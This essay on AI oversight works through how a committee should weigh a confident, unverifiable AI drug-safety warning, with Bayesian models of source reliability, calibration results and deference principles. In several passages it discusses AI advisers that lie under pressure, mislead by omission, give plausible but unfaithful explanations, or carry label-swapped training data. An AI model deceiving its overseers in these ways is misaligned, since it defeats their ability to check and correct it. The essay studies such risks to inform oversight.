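# How much an overseer should update on a confident recommendation it cannot verify

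## What is the overseer's problem?

In work on AI oversight, an overseer is a person, group or weaker AI system that must accept or reject a recommendation from a better-informed adviser, which may be human or machine. The overseer's problem arises when it cannot verify the recommendation, meaning it cannot establish whether the claim is true without trusting the adviser. It must then decide how much to update its beliefs and whether to act. The same problem arises with human experts, and much of the theory comes from work on that case.

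In a hypothetical case, an AI tells a drug safety committee, with 99% confidence, that a widely used drug does serious harm and that the committee should withdraw it. The conclusion rests on an analysis of patient records that nobody on the committee can follow or repeat. Before the message arrived, the committee put the probability of serious harm at 1%, because doctors had prescribed the drug for years without obvious trouble. In a variant of the case, there were already some worrying signs, so the committee started at 20%.

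The committee can ask the AI for its reasons, but that may not help much. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain why in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. An explanation from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that generates text, need not describe how the model reached its answer, and an explanation optimised to sound plausible can mislead. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements about rooms and speakers. An organiser who picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records has at least a 1 in 50 chance of catching a faulty schedule, but the drug committee has no check of that kind.

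### Competence and honesty

The committee is uncertain about both the drug and the adviser. The AI may be incompetent or dishonest, and people often confuse the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines terms that distinguish them. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports what the agent itself considers most probable. In the paper's example, an AI reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and has to say whether the sun was shining. If it gives its best guess, it is honest, but it may still be wrong.

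An incompetent AI might mistake the effects of illness for effects of the drug because doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who were already very ill. It would believe what it told the committee. A dishonest AI would rate the drug as probably safe and call it harmful anyway, perhaps because its training had rewarded raising alarms. This definition of honesty covers the AI's answer but not the confidence it states. An AI that put the probability of harm at 55% would be honest in this sense if it answered "harmful". If it added that it was 99% confident, it would mislead the committee about what the committee most needs to know.

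Someone can also be dishonest without saying anything false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an old example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. An AI could mislead the committee in the same way by giving it an accurate list of deaths among people who took the drug and leaving out that similar patients who did not take it died at the same rate.

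Researchers can measure the two properties separately, at least roughly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave language models a reason to assert something false, then asked each model about the same fact in a neutral way to find out what it "believed". They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates of lying may be a poor guide to current systems. The test also counted only outright falsehoods, so Mary would have passed it. Even so, a high score on a test of knowledge is no evidence of honesty.

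*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open research problems, defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false and incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. But according to the survey, honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. In practice, the committee usually has no such insight either.

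Competence and honesty together determine the adviser's reliability, meaning how closely its reports match the truth. If the committee knew the adviser's reliability, it wouldn't need to assess the two separately, because the reason an adviser errs doesn't affect a single update. But the committee has to estimate reliability from evidence, and most of the evidence it can get, such as examination scores and published benchmarks, is only about competence, so it must assess honesty separately.

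### What "99% confident" is worth

The committee knows that the AI attached the figure 99% to its claim, but not how often such claims from this AI turn out to be true. Only that frequency would give the committee a probability it could use. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model's stated confidence is more generated text, and that learning how people express confidence does not teach a model how often they are right.

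An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 99 in 100 of the claims it makes at 99% are correct. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this on open problems in mathematics (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were ill-posed or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine of them, or 10.3%.

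That is a very large gap, and the model had picked the problems itself. But the model's ratings were still informative. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems it rated highest. The drug case is also only loosely comparable, because the model was forecasting whether it would succeed at something hard, whereas the committee's adviser is expressing confidence in a finished conclusion. There is no particular reason to expect the same degree of overconfidence in both.

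*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the committee can just discount whatever figure it hears. The study put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four question categories, so a fixed discount would have made its figures worse. Five models scored worse than a person would by guessing at random and stating 25% every time. The paper adds that the stated probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder for a committee to treat 99% as a measurement.

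What the committee can do is treat the whole message, number included, as a piece of evidence, and ask how much more likely the AI would be to send it if the drug were harmful than if it were safe. That quantity is the likelihood ratio. It works most simply on odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. These are the prior odds, the ones the committee held before the message. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds, the ones it should hold afterwards:

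posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the AI would send a message like this one about 90 of every 100 harmful drugs and about 9 of every 100 safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10. A committee that started with odds of harm of 1 to 99 moves to 10 to 99, or about 9%, while one that started at 1 to 4 moves to 10 to 4, or about 71%. The first committee should still think the drug is probably safe, even though both received the same message.

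The 99% figure does not appear in that arithmetic. It matters only because it is part of what counts as "a message like this one". If the AI says 99% only in rare cases and is seldom wrong in them, few safe drugs will get such a message, and the ratio will be much higher than 10. If it says 99% about everything, the figure adds no information.

But nobody has given the committee the numbers 90 and 9. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies this situation. A DGP, or data-generating process, is the mechanism that turns facts into messages. It is unknown, in the paper's sense, when the person receiving a message has no likelihood function for it, nor even a list of candidates. A bank's fraud alert usually comes from such a process. According to the paper, these cases have no unique Bayesian answer to compare people's responses with until someone adds assumptions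 about how the source behaves.

So the committee has to assign probabilities to how reliable the AI is as well as to whether the drug is harmful. The AI's alarms may be ten times as likely for harmful drugs as for safe ones, or it may raise the alarm about nearly every drug it examines, in which case the ratio is close to 1 and the message is almost no evidence of harm. Uncertainty about the AI's reliability is second-order uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about the drug because the committee could reduce it by reviewing the AI's earlier alarms, without learning anything new about the drug. A surprising message, such as one that contradicts years of uneventful use, is some evidence that the drug is harmful and some evidence that the AI is faulty.

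### From belief to action

Even a committee that had settled on a probability would not yet know what to do. That depends on what is at stake. Set the value of leaving the drug on the market at 0, and suppose that withdrawing a harmful drug is worth +1 while withdrawing a safe one is worth −4, because patients lose a treatment that works. If p is the probability that the drug is harmful, the expected value of withdrawing it is

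p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

The expected value of acting is above zero only when p is greater than 0.8, the break-even probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. In general, if a correct withdrawal gains G and a mistaken one loses L, the break-even probability is L/(G + L).

The committee that reached 71% should therefore keep the drug on the market, even though it now thinks the drug is probably harmful, because withdrawal has an expected value of about −0.43. If a good substitute were available, the committee might reverse the weights, assigning +4 to removing a harmful drug and −1 to removing a safe one. The break-even probability would then be 0.2, so 71% would be more than enough to justify withdrawal. Two committees can agree entirely on the evidence and make opposite decisions without either being mistaken.

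Studies of how people use AI advice have not always respected this separation. They usually define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that no decision-maker can do this without already knowing the answer. They also argue that the definition leads to a contradiction. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, researchers infer that the person trusted it too little. Yet in several experiments most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is too much trust by the same definition.

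Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and measure how much payoff the person loses by comparison. Part of the loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases. By this standard, the committee that holds out at 71% has not made a mistake, even if the drug later proves harmful.

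### Why the problem grows

An adviser can know more than its overseer because it has seen more, or because it draws better conclusions from what both have seen. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second case with a drone whose operator receives the full feed from its laser sensors but cannot interpret it. Giving the operator more data would not help. Similarly, the drug committee may well have every patient record and still be unable to derive the conclusion from them.

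Both advantages are increasing. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a system that correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, against 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. The doctors were generalists, and hospitals would normally pass such cases to specialists, so the result does not show that the system knows more than the best human judge available. A month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An overseer would need more than three working days to check a single recommendation by redoing 27 hours of work.

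Training has made AI better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions. Progress is less even elsewhere. According to Newsroom America, the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Deciding which patients to compare and what counts as serious harm also takes judgment that is hard to score. The committee should be slow to assume that an AI that excels at programming is equally good at these decisions.

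Greater competence would not solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives only true answers when it is honest. The committee would have no reason to doubt such an adviser's competence, but it could still doubt the adviser's honesty, and a record of impressive performance does little to settle that doubt.

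The overseer can also bring in a specialist, but then it may have to take the specialist's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers had to decide how much to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

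### A comparison with a measured outcome

Researchers can rarely measure what an overseer gains by following advice of this sort, but financial markets are an exception. In the United States, company executives and directors must disclose trades in their own firms' shares, and members of Congress must disclose their trades too. These people may know things that the public does not. On the disclosure date, an outsider learns that one of them has bought a share, but not why, and must decide whether to buy it too. Researchers can later calculate the abnormal return, which is the part of the gain or loss that can't be explained by the share's risk and the movement of the general market.

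The parallel is imperfect because an insider who buys risks money and usually isn't trying to persuade anyone, while the AI addresses the committee directly and risks nothing. Insiders also trade for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as a tax bill. But researchers can measure insiders' returns separately from those of the people who follow them, and the two can differ if the price moves before outsiders can act. The drug committee will seldom get a result that clear. If it withdraws the drug, patients stop taking it, and much of the evidence that would have shown whether the AI was right is never collected.

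## How far should one unverified recommendation move a belief?

To put a likelihood ratio on the AI's alarm, the drug committee needs a model of how advisers go wrong. The standard one comes from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). They developed it for laboratory instruments, but philosophers and psychologists have since applied it to witnesses and experts.

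### A source that either knows or guesses

In this model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which says yes with a fixed probability a whether or not the claim is true. The overseer doesn't know which kind of source it has, and assigns probability r to its being reliable.

If the drug is harmful, a reliable AI will always raise the alarm and a randomiser will raise it with probability a. If the drug is safe, only a randomiser will raise it. So

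P(yes | harmful) = r + (1 − r)a

P(yes | safe) = (1 − r)a

and dividing one by the other gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose both committees are 90% sure that the AI is reliable and think an unreliable one would raise the alarm half the time. Then r is 0.9, a is 0.5, and the ratio is 19. The committee that started at 1% moves to about 16%, and the one that started at 20% moves to about 83%. If the break-even probability is 0.8, only the committee that started at 20% should now withdraw the drug. To get from 1% to 80% on a single alarm, the other committee would need a ratio of 396, so it would have to be about 99.5% sure that the AI was reliable.

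The value of a, the probability that a faulty AI raises the alarm, also matters. With r still at 0.9, the ratio is 10 if a faulty AI always raises the alarm and 901 if it does so only 1% of the time. The committee that started at 1% would end at 9% in the first case and 90% in the second.

Bovens and Hartmann's full model adds a step because an instrument often reports on a consequence of the hypothesis rather than on the hypothesis itself. Suppose the AI reports only that patients on the drug died more often than similar patients, and that such an excess appears for 90% of harmful drugs and 10% of safe ones. The ratio drops from 19 to about 6. Even a perfectly reliable AI couldn't raise it above 9, because the excess itself is only nine times as likely with a harmful drug as with a safe one.

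### What the alarm does to trust in the adviser

The alarm should also lower the committee's trust in the AI. Imagine 1,000 cases like this one, in which 10 of the drugs are harmful. In 900 cases the AI is reliable, and it raises the alarm about the 9 harmful drugs among them. In the other 100 cases it is a randomiser, and it raises the alarm 50 times. Only 9 of the 59 alarms come from a reliable AI, so the committee's trust in the AI should fall from 0.9 to about 0.15.

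After the alarm, there is a 15% chance that the AI is reliable, in which case the drug is certainly harmful. Otherwise the alarm carries no information, and the chance of harm is still the committee's original 1%. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives the 16%. For the committee that started at 20%, trust in the AI falls much less, to 78%.

With h for the prior probability of the claim, the general formula is

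P(reliable | yes) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

which is lower than r whenever h is lower than a. So an improbable claim counts against its source only if a faulty source would have made that claim more often than it is true. Suppose that one of 1,000 approved drugs has caused a cluster of deaths and the AI has to name it. Each drug starts at 0.1%, so any answer is improbable. But a faulty AI that picked a drug at random would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking this one. Trust stays at 0.9, and the committee should be about 90% sure that the AI has named the right drug.

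Now suppose that a faulty AI tends to blame whatever drug doctors prescribe most, and would name it 30% of the time. If the AI names that drug, the committee should be only about 3% sure that it is right. The prior was 0.1% in both versions, so an overseer who dismisses a claim just because it is improbable is ignoring how likely a faulty AI would be to make that claim.

### The ceiling set by the worst kind of adviser

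An adviser can be worse than a randomiser. For example, someone might have swapped the labels "harmful" and "safe" in the AI's training data, so that it raises the alarm exactly when a drug is safe. If the committee gives this inverted AI a probability of 1%, and lowers the randomiser's from 10% to 9% to make room, the ratio falls only from 19 to about 17. An adviser that misleads on purpose raises further problems, which depend on its goals.

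The possibility of an inverted AI matters more when the other possible kinds of AI are very reliable. Suppose the committee is 99% confident that the AI is perfectly reliable and gives the remaining 1% to its being inverted. An alarm would prove harm if the AI were certain to be reliable, but the 1% chance of inversion reduces the likelihood ratio to 99. A committee that starts out 1% confident that the drug is harmful therefore moves to 50%, and one that starts at 20% moves to 96%. More generally, if the probability that the AI is inverted is ε, no alarm can have a ratio above (1 − ε)/ε. The possibility of a randomiser also limits the ratio. If there is a 5% chance that the AI is a randomiser and raises an alarm about a safe drug, the ratio can't exceed 20, however good the AI is when it works.

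An AI cannot raise this ceiling by describing itself as more accurate. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study someone who has heard how accurate a source is but does not entirely believe it. Such a person gives weight τ (tau) to the stated accuracy and the remaining weight to a rival account of how the source behaves. The probability of a message is then a weighted average:

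P(message) = τ × (probability on the stated account) + (1 − τ) × (probability on the rival account)

The overseer estimates how likely the recommendation would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, then applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose an AI's developer states that the AI raises the alarm about 99% of harmful drugs and only 1 in 10,000 safe ones. If the statement is true, an alarm is 9,900 times as likely for a harmful drug as for a safe one. A committee that gives the statement a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise expects the AI to flag drugs by coin toss, gets a ratio of only 18.8. If the developer lowers the stated false alarm rate to one in a million, the ratio is still 18.8, because nearly all the false alarms the committee expects come from the possibility that the statement is wrong.

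When someone trusts a source completely, only the ratio of the two stated probabilities matters, so a rare message has the same effect as a common one with the same ratio. When trust is incomplete, the message's rarity matters too. For example, if one AI supposedly raises the alarm about 50% of harmful drugs and 0.5% of safe ones, and another about 1% and 0.01%, both stated ratios are 100. If the committee gives 10% weight to a rival account in which each AI raises the alarm about 5% of all drugs, harmful or safe, the ratios fall to about 48 and 2.8. The second falls further because an alarm from an AI that almost never raises one is more likely to be a malfunction. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam.

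They prove that people who let rarity matter in this way, but keep the other standard properties of Bayesian updating, behave as if they were using such a weighted average. The main property they keep is hard to object to. If the committee would leave the drug on the market knowing that the developer's statement was accurate, and would do the same knowing that the rival account was accurate, it should also do so when unsure which is accurate. Otherwise someone could charge it a small fee to change its decision, then tell it which account is accurate, and it would change back. The theorem doesn't supply the rival account or its weight, and the example above depends heavily on both.

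### The stated 99% as evidence

So far the message has been a plain yes. Adding "99%" strengthens it only if the AI attaches that figure to a larger share of its correct alarms than of its false ones. Suppose a plain alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, and the AI attaches "99%" to half of its correct alarms and a tenth of its false ones. Correct alarms are then five times as likely as false ones to carry the figure, so the ratio for the whole message is 19 × 5, or 95. The committee that started at 1% moves to 49%, and the one that started at 20% moves to 96%.

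By this calculation, an alarm with a lower figure attached is weaker evidence than a plain alarm. Half of the correct alarms and nine-tenths of the false ones come with a lower figure, so the ratio is about 11.

To accept the 99% as it stands, the 1% committee would have to raise its odds from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. It would therefore have to believe that at most about one safe drug in 9,800 draws an alarm at 99% confidence. The 20% committee needs a factor of only 396. Either committee might be right to have that much confidence in a very good AI, but the alarm alone gives it no reason to.

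### When it matters why the adviser errs

The committee doesn't know how reliable the AI is, and so far it has handled this uncertainty by averaging, which is enough for a single report. If the average chance of an alarm is 95% for a harmful drug and 5% for a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 19. The ratio is the same whether the AI is known to err 5% of the time, or there is a 10% chance that all its reports are coin tosses and a 90% chance that it never errs.

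But the committee has to average the chances of an alarm before it applies Bayes' rule. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, consider someone who knows only that a source is better than a randomiser and worse than perfect. They suggest treating all such sources as equally likely, working out the final probability for each, and averaging the results. After a single alarm, this takes a committee that started at 1% to 4.7% and one that started at 20% to 40%. Those figures are too high, because a surprising alarm is itself evidence that the source is one of the poorer ones. Averaging the chances of an alarm first gives a likelihood ratio of 2, and the answers become 2% and 33%.

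The reason for the errors matters once there is more than one report. Suppose the committee hears three alarms about the same drug. A single alarm has a ratio of 19 in each row of the table.

| How false alarms arise | Ratio after three alarms | From 1% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report has its own independent 5% chance of error | 6,859 | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| One source, 90% likely to be perfect, otherwise tossing a fresh coin each time | 73 | 42% | 95% |
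| One source that repeats its first answer | 19 | 16% | 83% |

If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so three ratios of 19 give 6,859. If all three answers come from a single source that may be tossing coins, the committee's 10% doubt about that source shrinks when the answers match but never disappears. If the source is only repeating itself, the answers after the first add no evidence.

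Bovens and Hartmann's model of repeated reports assumes that an unreliable source answers at random each time, as if flipping a fresh coin. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty sources rarely behave this way. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer twice, even if the data have nothing to do with the question. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. Their colleagues suspected a hidden bias in the experiment, and an identical second run would not have reassured them. Claveau therefore replaces the random source with one that is biased towards yes or towards no, whatever the truth, so a second report from it has no effect on the belief.

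The disagreement affects whether an overseer should consult one source twice or two independent sources. In the fresh-coin model, two reports from one source are sometimes better evidence, because their consistency shows that the source probably isn't tossing coins. This happens when (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half, so only when the overseer starts out with little trust. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, with r and a both at 0.2, two reports from one source raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while reports from two independent sources raise it to 77%. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources are always better evidence than one source consulted twice. When Claveau allows for partial independence, there are exceptions again, but only where trust in each source is below 0.18.

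Claveau's version seems closer to the committee's situation. If the AI mistakes the effects of illness for effects of the drug, it will probably do so each time it runs the analysis. Asking again can expose random slips, since its wording and even its answer may vary between runs, but three matching answers should raise the odds by much less than a factor of 6,859.

A second report of harm from the same AI can lower the probability that a drug is harmful. Suppose that 30% of harmful drugs and 1% of safe ones make heart attacks more common, that the same is true of strokes, and that the two effects are otherwise unrelated. The committee initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the drug is harmful and a 50% chance that the AI is a randomiser, which would report any given danger 90% of the time. When the AI reports more heart attacks, the probability of harm rises to about 25%. When it also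 reports more strokes, the probability falls to about 22%, because an AI that reports both dangers is probably a randomiser. Bovens and Hartmann derived the conditions for this effect. It occurs in the widest range of cases when the overseer has little trust in the source, when a faulty source would usually report danger, and when the dangers tested for are uncommon even with harmful drugs.

Agreement between independent advisers helps with both of the committee's uncertainties. If three separate AIs, each with r of 0.9 and a of 0.5, raise the alarm about the 1% drug, trust in the first falls from 0.9 to 0.15 after its own alarm, then rises to 0.74 when the second agrees and to 0.93 when the third does. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found a similar fall and recovery in people's judgments. They also discuss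 sources that share a background, such as doctors who all took the same poor course, whose agreement is weaker evidence even if they never spoke to each other. AIs trained on much the same data may well be in that position.

### Trust as a distribution

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a more flexible model than one in which a source is either perfect or guessing. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) sets out and defends their model. A source's reliability is the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that it says a claim is true when the claim is true. The model assumes that the source is equally good at recognising false claims. A source at 1 is always right, one at 0.5 is guessing, and one at 0 is always wrong. The overseer's trust is a probability distribution over these values.

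For a single report, only the average of that distribution, m, affects belief in the claim. The likelihood ratio is m/(1 − m), so an average of 0.95 again gives 19. An average of 0.5 leaves belief unchanged, and a lower average moves it away from what the source said. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer whose recommendation of one car over another may lead a wary customer to prefer the other. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model doesn't allow for this, because even its least reliable source leaves belief unchanged.

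Trust changes too. If the overseer gives the message a probability of h before hearing it, then each possible reliability x gains or loses weight in proportion to

xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)

When h is above 0.5 this favours high values of x, so an expected message raises trust and an unexpected one lowers it. How much trust changes depends on the spread of the distribution as well as its average. Suppose two committees both start at 1% and put the AI's average reliability at 0.95. The first thinks the AI is either perfect or guessing. The second is fairly sure that it is right more than 90% of the time (its distribution is Beta(19, 1), which rises ever more steeply to a peak at 1). The alarm takes both to 16%, but average reliability falls to 0.58 for the committee that thought the AI might be guessing and only to 0.91 for the other. If the AI then raises the alarm about an unrelated drug, the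 likelihood ratio is about 1.4 for the first committee and 10 for the second.

Assuming that a source recognises true and false claims equally well simplifies the mathematics but suits rare alarms badly. It implies that an AI which misses 5% of harmful drugs also raises the alarm about 5% of safe ones. Under this assumption, a message that the overseer thought less than 50% likely always lowers trust. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the threshold is the parameter a, which a committee can set low if it knows its AI seldom raises false alarms.

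### Should the content of a message change trust in its source?

Both models let the overseer trust an adviser less for saying something improbable, which is convenient because the overseer doesn't need to know whether the adviser was right. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow have used simulations to test whether this is wise.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared simulated agents that revised their trust by Olsson's rule with agents that never revised it. Each agent started with an average trust of 0.66 and received ten pieces of evidence, according to *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019). The two kinds of agent ended up about equally accurate, but the agents that revised their trust did slightly worse when the evidence was good. They were also no better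 at detecting sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model allows for such sources.

Suppose an agent starts at 50% belief in a claim, with an average trust of two-thirds in a source that is always wrong, and the source says yes twice. The first yes raises the agent's belief to 67%. The second raises it to 80% and, because it agrees with the belief that the first yes produced, also raises the agent's trust in the source to 0.70.

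Revising trust did somewhat better when the agents began with accurate background knowledge. Merdes (2018) summarises the results similarly in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, saying that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the background knowledge is accurate enough. Even then, von Sydow and colleagues found that errors stayed high over much of the range they tested.

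Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated communities of 30 to 90 agents. As before, revising trust made little difference to accuracy, but it divided some communities. When agents did not communicate, some communities that revised their trust split into camps that were almost certain of opposite answers, even though the agents aimed only to be accurate. This never happened in communities with fixed trust. Communication made the splits more common. In the 2019 simulations, communicating agents that revised their trust approached the truth fastest, but some groups then got stuck on the wrong answer. The researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret this. Reaching the right answer quickly could be worth some risk of lasting error if, for example, there may be a tiger in the forest.

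These results count against Olsson's rule more than against Bayesian reasoning. The rule stores belief in the claim and trust in the source as two separate numbers, without the connection between them. After one alarm about the 1% drug, the committee should think that the drug is certainly harmful *if* the AI is reliable. It loses this connection if it writes down "16% harmful, 15% reliable" and treats the two numbers as unrelated. For three alarms from the source that may be tossing coins, the exact answer was 42%, but updating the two numbers separately gives about 23%. Separate updating also makes the order of the messages matter, which it shouldn't when each bears on the same unchanging facts. The committee can avoid these errors by going back to its original assumptions and calculating from the whole set of messages.

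The committee still has to rely on its own prior, and exact calculation doesn't help if the prior is bad. Suppose the committee says 1% when a careful look at the evidence already available would have given 20%. It will cut its trust in the AI to 0.15 when it should have cut it to 0.78, and will then largely ignore the AI's next warning as well. This is especially dangerous when the adviser knows more than the overseer, because such an adviser is useful mainly when it says something the overseer didn't expect. The committee also has only one alarm, so its errors have little chance to cancel out. According to Hahn and colleagues, someone who misjudges the strength of their evidence will still reach the truth eventually if they have plenty of independent pieces of evidence and know whether each one counts for or against the claim.

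The committee should probably use the lower trust when deciding about this drug, but not yet mark the AI down permanently, because that judgment depends on a prior the committee may have to revise. If a later trial shows that the drug was harmful, trust in the AI should rise to about 0.95, higher than before the alarm. If the trial shows that the drug was safe, trust falls to zero in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because a reliable source in that model never makes a mistake. That is much too harsh for any real adviser, so a committee that expects to learn from results would do better with Olsson's distribution.

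## When should the overseer adopt the adviser's probability?

The drug committee's calculations depended on guesses about how often the AI would raise an alarm about harmful drugs and about safe ones. If the AI is an expert, the committee might skip those guesses and simply adopt the AI's probability. Under this principle, which philosophers call reflection, someone who learns that an expert's probability for a claim is x should also give the claim probability x.

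Sometimes the overseer clearly should adopt the adviser's probability. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes two people who share everything they know and agree on a probability. The first then gathers more evidence while the second learns nothing new. As long as the first forgets nothing, the second should adopt whatever probability the first reports.

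### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection fails if the expert may be unsure of its own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest. An expert in their sense can be the probability that the available evidence supports, as well as a person or a machine. When evidence is hard to interpret, even a correct reading can leave some doubt about whether it is correct.

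Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the drug is harmful and a correct analysis of the patient records gives a 90% probability of harm, or the drug is safe and a correct analysis gives 20%. The committee can't do the analysis and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. It then learns that the correct analysis gives 90% and applies reflection.

1. It must take over every probability in the correct analysis, including the 10% probability that the drug is safe.
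2. The drug is safe only if the correct analysis gives 20%. So the committee must think there is a 10% chance that the correct analysis gives 20%.
3. But it has just learned that the correct analysis gives 90%, so it should put that chance at zero.

The same contradiction arises with any modest expert, meaning one that doubts it is the expert. Reflection makes the overseer adopt those doubts even though the overseer has just learned that they are unfounded.

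One popular repair, called new reflection, is to adopt the probability that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. In the example this is 100%, and the contradiction disappears. But Dorst and colleagues show that new reflection is too permissive. Suppose an expert gives harm a probability of 20% when the drug is harmful and 80% when it is safe. If this expert learned that it was the expert with the 20% figure, it too would conclude that the drug was harmful. A committee could therefore satisfy new reflection while knowing that the expert always gives the false answer the higher probability, and anyone who let the expert bet for them would lose every time.

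### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. An overseer defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, it expects to do at least as well by acting on the expert's probabilities as by acting on its own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call total trust: on learning that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. In symbols, for every quantity X and every number t,

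E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

where E is the overseer's estimate. X could be a number of deaths or the payoff from a decision. For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate is then just a probability. The principle also implies its mirror image, with "at most" in place of "at least".

The modest expert passes this test. If the committee learns that the correct analysis gives at least 90%, its own probability of harm rises to 100%, which is above 90%. If it learns only that the analysis gives at least 20%, it learns nothing new and stays at 50%, which is above 20%. Letting the expert decide also has a higher expected value. With the earlier stakes of +1 for withdrawing a harmful drug and −4 for withdrawing a safe one, a committee at 50% would leave the drug on the market and get 0. The expert would withdraw the drug at 90% and leave it on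 the market at 20%, which is right in both cases and has an expected value of 0.5. The committee's own choice would not be better under any other stakes, because the expert's probability is closer to the truth than 50% in both cases.

Even so, the committee can do better than letting the expert decide. If the loss from withdrawing a safe drug were 19 instead of 4, the break-even probability would be 0.95, and an expert who put the probability of harm at 90% would keep a harmful drug on the market. A committee that drew its own conclusion from the expert's 90% would withdraw the drug.

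A simple case shows why delegation is a mistake when total trust fails. Suppose the AI will estimate that withdrawing the drug saves either 100 lives or 20. If the estimate is 100, the committee expects the true figure to be 60. The committee could instead restrict the drug to certain patients, which would save 90 lives for sure. An AI in control of the decision would withdraw the drug whenever its estimate was 100, so in those cases the committee would expect to save 60 lives instead of 90. The proof that total trust always makes delegation worthwhile is harder, but it covers every decision with a finite number of options and possible outcomes.

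Total trust has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which someone assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities and trusts an expert about the probability of every claim. A bet wins 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert would accept the bet in all three cases, but the person would expect to lose 0.26 on it. Similarly, an overseer could trust an AI about whether a drug causes harm and still have reason to doubt its estimate of how many deaths to expect.

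### Trust and accuracy

Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust in an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people expect to score best on it by giving their real estimate. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0).

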